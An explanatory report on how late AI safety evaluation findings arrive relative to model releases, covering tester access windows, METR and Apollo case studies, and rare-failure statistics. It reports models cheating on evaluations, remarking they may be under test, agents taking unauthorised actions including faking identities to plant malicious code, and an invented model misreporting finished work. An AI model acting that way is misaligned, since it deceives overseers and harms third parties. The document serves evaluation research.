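# How late safety evaluation findings arrive relative to AI model releases

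## What does it mean for a safety finding to be late?

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could do or enable, or how well its safeguards (the measures meant to stop harmful use) work. Companies that develop the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests before releasing a model, and outside organisations run more before and after release. The results help decide whether to release the model, to whom and with which safeguards, and later whether to repair or withdraw it. A finding is late when it arrives after a decision that it could have changed. To say how late it is, we need to know at what stage of the model's life it arrived.

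### The life of a model

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* notes that international frameworks don't divide the AI life cycle consistently, and uses five phases, from design to end of life. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) divides the life cycle into at least fifteen steps. The stages that matter for the timing of findings are training, internal deployment, outside testing, limited preview, general release, updates, replacement and retirement.

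Testers often evaluate a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, while training continues. This produces results sooner, but the tested version may differ from the one customers get. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that a former technical employee called this bad practice when OpenAI was preparing its o3 model. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, under which the company will "typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training", with no fixed interval.

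Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work, often starts well before the public hears of the model. OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship, to its own staff weeks before launch. Before staff could use it, the model had to go through what OpenAI calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process", a check on its behaviour that could delay internal use.

Outside testing usually comes late in this sequence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo is a testing organisation working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in earlier access.

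The model then reaches customers, sometimes through a staged release, which gives access to successively larger groups with a decision between stages. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Semafor compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model (*OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). On the day of release, OpenAI also published Astra's system card, the developer's document on a model's tests and safeguards.

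After release, the developer updates the model, in time replaces it with a newer one as its main offering, and finally retires it. The old model may stay on sale after it is replaced. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code through which developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, monitoring lasts from the day a model goes on the market until its retirement from the market, even if a newer model replaces it before then.

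### Who tests, and from when

The developer can test any checkpoint at any time. Signatories to the EU Code agree to carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and to run lighter tests at trigger points during its development and use. They can set these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access.

Outside organisations that work by agreement with the developer come next. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that their access before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days, with some getting less than a week. A newer arrangement puts evaluators inside the company. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would have employee-like access, according to NPR's *This is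 how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models both before and after release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's account of its first year, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. A standard tier with manual work takes one to two weeks. A tier with full expert red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave, can take several weeks. A worrying result in a lighter tier triggers the next, so the longest and most thorough tests start last.

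Academics without an agreement start testing at release, on the product as sold. Charnock and colleagues point out that the product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that request limits can make results statistically weak. These academics also need access to a model after a newer one has replaced it, or nobody can repeat the experiment.

Users and attackers start testing a model when they gain access through a preview or the general release. They are by far the largest group of testers, and an attacker who finds a weakness has a strong reason to keep it secret.

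### Where a fix can go

People rarely use a model without the system that the developer builds around it. This system includes classifiers that screen requests and answers for harmful content, a system prompt that gives the model standing instructions before a conversation begins, tools such as web search, and routing rules that determine which model answers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes post-release changes to the model, such as further training or compression of its weights, from changes to the system that leave the weights as they were, such as a revised classifier, system prompt or routing rule.

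A developer can respond to a finding by changing the model or the product built on it. It can retrain the model to refuse a kind of request, or leave the model alone and have a classifier block the request. Tests can also target either the model or the product. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) separates the evaluation of a base model from that of the product, where the tests depend entirely on the intended use and often end in pilots or a staged rollout. A sound result about the base model may arrive long before anyone has evaluated the product.

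Every finding also applies to a particular version of a model, and outsiders have trouble telling which version they are using. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to models through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. All nine offered dated or versioned model names, and five documented a way to keep using a fixed snapshot. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model behind the API was the one described in the safety documents. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name "deepseek-chat" continuously from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. Because the survey used only public documents and ordinary access, it cannot measure how often companies change a model without telling anyone.

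All this concerns hosted models, which run on computers that the developer or a partner controls. The developer can change a classifier for everyone at once, or switch the model off. If a model is open-weight, meaning anybody can download its parameters, the developer can publish a better version but cannot recall or patch the copies people already have. The EU Code reflects this difference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories protect a model's parameters against theft until they publish them for download or securely delete them. The release of an open-weight model is the developer's last decision that affects every copy, so a finding that arrives the next day is, in effect, much later than the same finding about a hosted model.

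### The intervals on one timeline

The case below is invented. Model A is a hosted model, and Model B is its successor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March | The developer's staff begin to use Model A in their own work |
| 16 March | Outside testers get access |
| 20 March | A tester finds an unwanted tendency: Model A sometimes reports work as done that it has not done |
| 23 March | A limited preview opens to a few companies |
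| 30 March | General release |
| 9 April | An attacker gets past the safeguards and uses Model A in a break-in |
| 29 April | An academic finds the same weakness in the safeguards and reports it to the developer |
| 4 May | The developer, searching its logs, notices the break-in |
| 13 May | A new classifier closes the weakness |
| 15 June | Model B comes out; new training has removed the tendency |
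| 28 June | The academic publishes the evaluation of Model A |
| 30 September | The developer retires Model A |

Six intervals follow from these dates. "Release" here means general release.

| Interval | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Access window | From a tester's first access to the release | 16 to 30 March: 14 days |
| Discovery lag | From the release to the finding of a weakness | 30 March to 29 April: 30 days |
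| Detection lag | From a harmful event to the moment the responsible organisation notices it | 9 April to 4 May: 25 days |
| Fix lag | From the finding of a weakness to a working remedy | 29 April to 13 May: 14 days |
| Exposure window | The time during which a weakness exists in a system that people can use | 23 March to 13 May: 7 + 30 + 14 = 51 days |
| Publication lag | From the release to the publication of an evaluation | 30 March to 28 June: 90 days |

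A weakness found before release has a negative discovery lag. The tendency found on 20 March has a discovery lag of minus 10 days.

Software security researchers have been making such measurements for longer, and the difficulties they face also apply here. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, give each interval exactly one start and one end and keep its sign, because averaging positive and negative values mixes two different populations. Among 3,758 software vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation, they could date the public disclosure for 98% and a patch for 15.7%, but they could not find in open records when anyone had told the vendor about any of them. A missing date proves little, because a patch can exist without being recorded.

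Recorded dates are also later than the events they record. In the same data, 1,041 exploitation dates fall on days when a catalogue listed or imported a whole backlog, although the exploitation had begun earlier, often years earlier. For Model A, the academic's report gives a discovery lag of 30 days, but the attacker must have known of the weakness by 9 April, day 10. A discovery lag taken from published reports is therefore an upper limit on the time until somebody found the weakness.

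The length of the access window depends on whether it is counted in calendar or business days, and on which version of the model starts the count. Fourteen calendar days are ten business days, half of the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations. If the developer had trained Model A further until 24 March, the testers would have had the released version for only six days. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists possible starting points for a waiting period before internal use: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any that sufficiently resembles the version deployed.

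The exposure window above starts with the preview, when people outside the company could first use Model A. If the developer's staff are counted too, the window starts on 2 March and lasts 72 days. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of flaws in encryption software, counts a flaw as exploitable until the affected user has installed the patch. Many users keep running old versions, so the patch's release date is only the earliest the window could end. On a hosted model, the developer installs a new classifier for everybody, so release and installation nearly coincide. With an open-weight model, installation can come long after release, and some copies are never updated.

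Regulatory deadlines can exclude detection lag. The EU Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. For the break-in of 9 April, the deadline would be 9 May, so a report made 30 days after the event would still be on time.

### Late for which decision?

The academic's finding of 29 April came 30 days too late for the decision to release Model A, but 47 days before the release of Model B, early enough for the developer to test the new model for the same weakness. Outsiders read about the finding on 28 June, 13 days after Model B's release, so a company choosing whether to adopt Model B on its first day could not have used it.

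Late results keep some value because they let evaluators compare new systems with older ones, which UK AISI gives as one purpose of its tests after release. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 published records, found that the newest model named in a record was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. But it does not call such work obsolete. It argues that a 500-day-old study may still be authoritative about a past intervention, while a 20-day-old benchmark may already be misleading. Late findings become a problem when readers take a conclusion about an old model as a statement about current ones.

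Some findings arrive in time to affect a release decision. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after it determined that the model's hacking ability could reach the "critical" level of the company's risk framework. That timing doesn't show whether OpenAI knew this before its staff began to use the model.

### Three kinds of finding, and how they age

NPR divides evaluations into those that examine a system's capabilities, those that look for problematic behaviour, and those that assess the state of a company's safety protocols. The EU Code similarly lists capabilities and propensities (a model's inclinations) separately, and puts the vulnerability of guardrails to removal in another list.

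Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, lie in a model's weights. Once testers have shown that a model has one, the finding holds for as long as those weights are in use. A finding that a model lacks a capability can become outdated even if the weights stay the same. UK AISI names new tools, longer inputs and better methods of drawing out a model's abilities as reasons to test again, since any of them can enable a model to do something it couldn't do in earlier tests. Capability findings also serve as a warning about other models. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), leading open-weight models now perform comparably to closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If a test revealed a dangerous capability in a closed model 30 days after release, comparable open-weight models could be expected roughly three to six months later. This estimate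 is loose because equal benchmark scores do not show that an open-weight model would be as useful to an attacker.

A weakness in safeguards is specific to a particular configuration of model and system. A new classifier can make the finding out of date in an afternoon, and a later change can bring the weakness back. A measured failure rate does not carry over to the next model either. For example, OpenAI states, from its own tests, that Astra is significantly more robust against jailbreaks (ways past a model's safeguards) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The method of attack may well carry over, so a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) is worth trying on the successor even after the developer has blocked it on the old model.

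An unwanted tendency, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned, comes largely from training, and a classifier may not catch it. Further training can weaken it, strengthen it or replace it with another, so a finding about one checkpoint is uncertain evidence about the next. In the invented case, the fix came only with Model B, so the fix lag was 87 days, from 20 March to 15 June. Customers who stayed with Model A were still using a model with the tendency until 30 September.

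A model's tendencies also matter before customers have access to it. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal deployment, for instance if a model with aims of its own interferes with the training of its successor. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo holds that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The tester's finding of 20 March came ten days before Model A's release, but the developer's staff had already been working with the model for 18 days.

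## How much time do testers get before a release?

The outside testers of the invented Model A had 14 days. Most real access windows disclosed since late 2024 lasted between a few days and about four weeks. The published figures don't all measure the same thing. Some run from a tester's first access to the release, and others count only the days of testing. The oldest figures cover a whole group of testers and don't show how long any one of them had the model.

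### The disclosed windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the fullest list of dates. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, did the research. The author made spot checks and corrections, and advises readers to check the original sources.

Several entries match those sources. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives the same periods for UK AISI and for CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its system card for Opus 4.6 confirms the entries for UK AISI and Apollo Research. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models work on their own, published a dated log of its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the log matches the list. The Future of Life Institute gives the same first day of access for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The list is the only source for the other entries up to GPT-5.5.

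Less is known about how long testers had with the newest models. METR describes what kind of access it had to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no dates. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports whether UK AISI tested two September 2026 releases, but not for how long.

The access windows in the table are in calendar days.

| Model and release | Tester | Access window | Testing time | Source |
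|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Not stated; recruiting began about 7 months ahead | Not stated | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | Not stated | "A number of weeks" | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Group of red-teamers | About 2.5 months (inferred) | Early March to late June, past the release | miclchen |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 15 days | 12 days | miclchen |
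| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | About a week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | 7 days of access | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks | miclchen |
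| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | A week or less | miclchen, Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days, up to METR's report | Two weeks | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days from the start of testing | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Anthropic |
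| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | UK AISI | None, reportedly | None | IT Pro |
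| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | Not stated | IT Pro |

Testing usually stops some days before the release. METR got access to o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and finished testing on 9 September, three days before the model came out. It delivered preliminary results for GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. The developer has only those last days to act on the complete results before customers get the model.

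The companies' own answers suggest that some testers get longer. For its index of developers' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest period of continuous access they had given an outside tester before release. OpenAI reported more than two and at most three weeks for GPT-5, Google DeepMind reported more than three and at most five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their testers, so their figures can't be checked against the testers' accounts. The longest period a company has given is also a poor guide to how long its testers usually get.

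The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. METR did evaluate models from DeepSeek and the Qwen family in 2025, but it marks these evaluations "No company involvement" in *Evaluation reports*, its list of published work.

A testing window that ends with the public release can also look more generous than it was, because the developer's staff may already be using the model. According to the institute's survey, outside testers of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had put the model into broad internal use. So even METR's 28-day window, the longest in the table for a single named tester, ended too late to inform that decision. xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai said their outside tests ended before broad internal use.

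### Has the time become shorter?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (summarised in Chivers, 2025, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*). According to The Decoder's account of the same article, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3 had only days. People involved complained that testing was less thorough and had too few resources, and said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

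The article also reported that OpenAI had run one kind of promised test only on older, less capable models. In these tests, the developer gives a model extra training on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, to find out how much it could help someone determined to misuse it. The tests require specially made datasets and outside experts, so they are among the first things developers scale back when time is short.

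OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's other answer, that the tested checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, is hard for outsiders to check because the developer usually makes the comparison itself. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* states that red-teamers had a near-final checkpoint, that the launched version included small further improvements, and that OpenAI judged the red-teamers' results still valid. Anthropic made a similar judgement about Opus 4.5. The released version refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the snapshot UK AISI had tested, and remarked somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour and expected that UK AISI's tests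 would again find no sabotage. The evidence for Opus 4.6 is better than a developer's assurance, because UK AISI itself confirmed afterwards that its conclusions appeared to fit the final model too.

The contrast between months and days is less clear than it sounds. METR had 15 days to test o3 and the smaller o4-mini according to OpenAI, or three weeks according to METR, so the newspaper's sources were probably describing other testers. The six months for GPT-4 refer to the whole testing period. GPT-4o's red-teamers likewise worked over almost four months, but with various snapshots of the model, and nobody has published how long any one red-teamer had access.

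Comparisons are fairer when they follow one tester at one developer. METR's window at OpenAI grew from 9 days for o1-preview to 28 for GPT-5 within a year, then fell to 15 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer (*GPT-5 is no slowdown*) that OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access to GPT-5 than usual, which made the evaluation more meaningful. UK AISI's testing time at Anthropic went from a week or less for Sonnet 4.5 to 8 days for Opus 4.5, 3 working days for Opus 4.6, and reportedly none for Mythos 5.1. The table doesn't support a general trend since late 2024, because it has few points and counts the whole window for METR but testing days for UK AISI. It does show that testers seldom get the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example. METR's window for GPT-5 was exactly 20 business days, if its access lasted until the release.

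In July 2026, some testers complained to Axios that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). The article doesn't name the models, so their accounts can't fill any gaps in the table. A day of access may also allow less testing than it seems. According to the article, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, quickly reach its usage limit, and then can't run large evaluations in the days they have. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind and xAI said they gave outside testers higher limits than the public but still capped their use, while Z.ai said it set no limits.

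The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that Anthropic was releasing a model every month or two and giving outsiders only days to evaluate it. He had earlier criticised OpenAI for short evaluation periods.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", he told Axios. This dependence could also affect what becomes public. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both METR reports mentioned above. The one on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contains a log with dates, but the later one on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't. METR says the reviews didn't change its conclusions, and nothing suggests that OpenAI asked it to leave out the dates. We can't assume that undisclosed windows resemble the disclosed ones, because developers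 have a reason to publish long windows, such as four weeks, and testers have a reason to publish short ones, such as three days.

### What uses up the days

METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a two-week testing period can go. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day, it received a version whose reasoning it could read and sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether anything in training might have led the model to hide what it can do. METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most critical questions on 10 November, and on 11 November METR learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day, it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

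All the results in the published report come from after the bug notice, except those that clearly concern the early checkpoint. METR therefore had two days to collect new results before the first draft went out, and at most a week before it published on 19 November. In the preceding eight days, METR could practise on the earlier versions, but this produced few of the final numbers.

Testers also have to adapt their setup to each model. METR runs models inside a scaffold, a program that lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's interface for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked a setting that the scaffold normally uses, so each step used more tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). METR therefore gave the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest allowance so far.

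Such adjustments can change the result. METR's first runs of o1-preview and o1-mini understated what the models could do, and a small amount of work on the scaffold improved their performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended, and it said that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities.

The tests also need debugging. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half of the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the estimate was 2 hours and 42 minutes. But when METR's staff read failed runs of an earlier checkpoint, they found seven tasks that were ambiguous or broken, for instance because they required something the model had no means of doing. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours and 28 minutes. The error margins were already wide, from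 75 minutes to almost six hours, so the correction did not change METR's judgement of the risk.

Successful runs need checking too, because models sometimes cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the task. An automatic monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people who read those 27 found that 14 were real cheating. Counting these as failures lowered the estimate from about 3 hours and 48 minutes to about 2 hours and 45 minutes. This is relevant to OpenAI's argument about automation, because the monitor saved METR from reading several hundred transcripts, but almost half of its flags were false and only a person could tell which ones.

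GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not produce a usable time horizon estimate. Its cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR estimates a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if the cheating runs are discarded. More days might have allowed METR to repair the tasks and run them again, although METR doesn't claim in its report that time was the obstacle.

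Some tests are slow because they depend on people. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.5 helps experts plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus by having PhD-level participants work on the task for four days, with or without the model. Recruiting, scoring and analysis take additional time. Although Anthropic can access its models at any time, it ran this trial and its expert red-teaming on an earlier snapshot because they take longer, and used automated tests to argue that the released model performed equivalently.

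Charnock and colleagues describe what testers can do with different amounts of time, and they treat one to three weeks as short. In that time, testers can apply existing benchmarks and familiar red-teaming methods, which is often enough to find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed tests. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a partial exception, because METR repeated its tests within two weeks, though it used an existing set of tasks.

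A longer period lets testers build evaluations for the particular model and run them often enough for reliable statistics. It also takes up more of the developer's staff time, may delay the release, and leaves more time for the model to change during testing. Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work. A larger team could have done some of the work faster, but would have waited just as long for OpenAI's answers and for the final checkpoint.

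New tests can be slow and expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. His company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Testers have to build a benchmark like this before their access window opens.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

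Apollo Research tests models for signs that they deceive people or pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release and then declined to say anything about how safe the model was. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second one on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than the 12 days between the first checkpoint and the release.

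In preliminary tests, Apollo found no cases of severe misbehaviour. However, the model very often remarked that it might be in a test, and a model may behave better than usual in what looks like a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's system card says, in a statement Apollo helped write and endorsed, that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends.

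UK AISI tested the same model for three working days and did report results. It tested whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research when used inside a company, and found no case of this. The model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with around 60% for the two previous models. UK AISI's description of its methods says that an evaluation with manual work takes one to two weeks, so three days was short by its standards.

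The difference probably lies in what each organisation needed to build. UK AISI had already tested Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 for the same kind of sabotage, and had developed its own testing software by the time of Opus 4.5, so it could run a similar procedure on the new model and compare the results. In its tests, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, so the problem that stopped Apollo rarely appeared in what the model said. But UK AISI warned that its findings were less certain because it had tried only a small number of scenarios and because Opus 4.6, when asked, was better than its predecessors at telling a simulation from real use.

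Apollo's decision did not delay Anthropic, which released the model without the assessment. A reader who saw only that Apollo had tested Opus 4.6 before release could easily have been reassured. The system card prevents that by printing Apollo's statement, but a table of access windows does not, because Apollo's 12 days look better in it than UK AISI's three.

### UK AISI and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 only to approved partners, all of them US organisations. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, explains that Mythos shares its underlying model with the generally available Claude Fable 5.1, but lets vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Mythos before release, although similar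 US organisations had been able to. According to IT Pro, this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

Anthropic has not confirmed a reason for the decision. UK officials feared it was part of a wider protectionist turn among US technology companies. Ticong points out that the restriction to US organisations does not explain the decision by itself, because UK AISI had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had limited it in much the same way.

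In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with early safeguards and internal security information. It said their findings had led it to change its defences.

UK AISI also had a particular reason to want access, because weeks earlier it had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so the test did not represent ordinary commercial use.

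Anthropic ran its own test of Mythos 5.1 in simulation and found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. It warned that the test does not predict behaviour in the real world. The improvement may well be real, but UK AISI had no opportunity to check it before the release.

In early September the case still looked like an exception. The UK's Cabinet Office told IT Pro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before. By 25 September there were reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). This would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

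## Why do tests before release miss weaknesses?

Even a tester with METR's 28 days would miss some weaknesses. A failure may be too rare to appear in a test of practical size, or it may occur only in conditions that the testers didn't reproduce. The model may detect that it is being tested, or its abilities may exceed what the test can measure. The developer may also change the model after the test. More time helps with some of these causes but does very little about others.

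### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it. It passes all of n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, so testers see at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a failure happens once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance (1 − 0.999999^10,000) of triggering it at least once. If customers then use the model 100 million times a day, the failure happens about 100 times a day.

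If n tests produce no failures, we can still say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the failure rate at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 100 million uses | Chance that this many tests reveal a one-in-a-million failure |
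|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 | 63% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 | 95% |

More time helps here only if testers use it to run more tests. At 10,000 a day, 3 million tests would take 300 days, far longer than any disclosed access window. A developer with enough computing power could run them much faster, but an outside tester with a usage limit could not.

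A person or an automatic grader also has to judge 3 million answers. If the grader is automatic and wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it produces about 3,000 false alarms for every three real failures. It can also miss real failures. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has cautioned that AI graders may overlook harmful information, and gives the example of a grader that rates an answer as safe because it includes a warning.

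The formula treats each test as a random draw from real use. Red-teamers instead pick the requests most likely to cause trouble, so they can find a severe failure in far fewer attempts, but they can't tell how often ordinary customers will encounter it. The more harm a failure does, the rarer it has to be. A hundred usable sets of weapon instructions a day would be far worse than a hundred rude answers. Yet according to *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate and ignore severity.

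### Forecasting from small tests

Testers can learn more from a small test if they measure how close the model came to failing. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand tries looks safe to a tester who tries it once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words.

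The forecast depends on the few most dangerous requests in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), which rises as q rises. Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest score among n requests grows roughly linearly with log n. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests. Each tenfold increase in requests raises the expected top score by the same amount, so a test of 1,000 requests can yield a forecast for 100,000.

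Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using models from Anthropic, where most of the researchers work. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against as many as 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the most dangerous request were within a factor of ten of the true value.

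Across all settings, 72% of these forecasts came that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates matter most here because they can make a developer too confident about releasing a model.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. A smaller check used sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

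Jones and colleagues also assume that real requests resemble the test requests and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They tested at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, though they say deployed models process billions of requests a day.

A newer method takes its test requests from real use to make them more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes users' conversations with an existing model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and automatic graders count the bad replies to predict how the model will behave after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI checks the prediction by running the same graders on real conversations with it.

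The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content, such as sexual material, changed by at least half, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult requests, were right in 54%, close to chance. Across all the tracked kinds of misbehaviour, the replay was right 84% of the time.

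But when Williams and colleagues forecast the actual rates for GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the last one. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories that had changed substantially, which are the ones where a developer most needs a warning.

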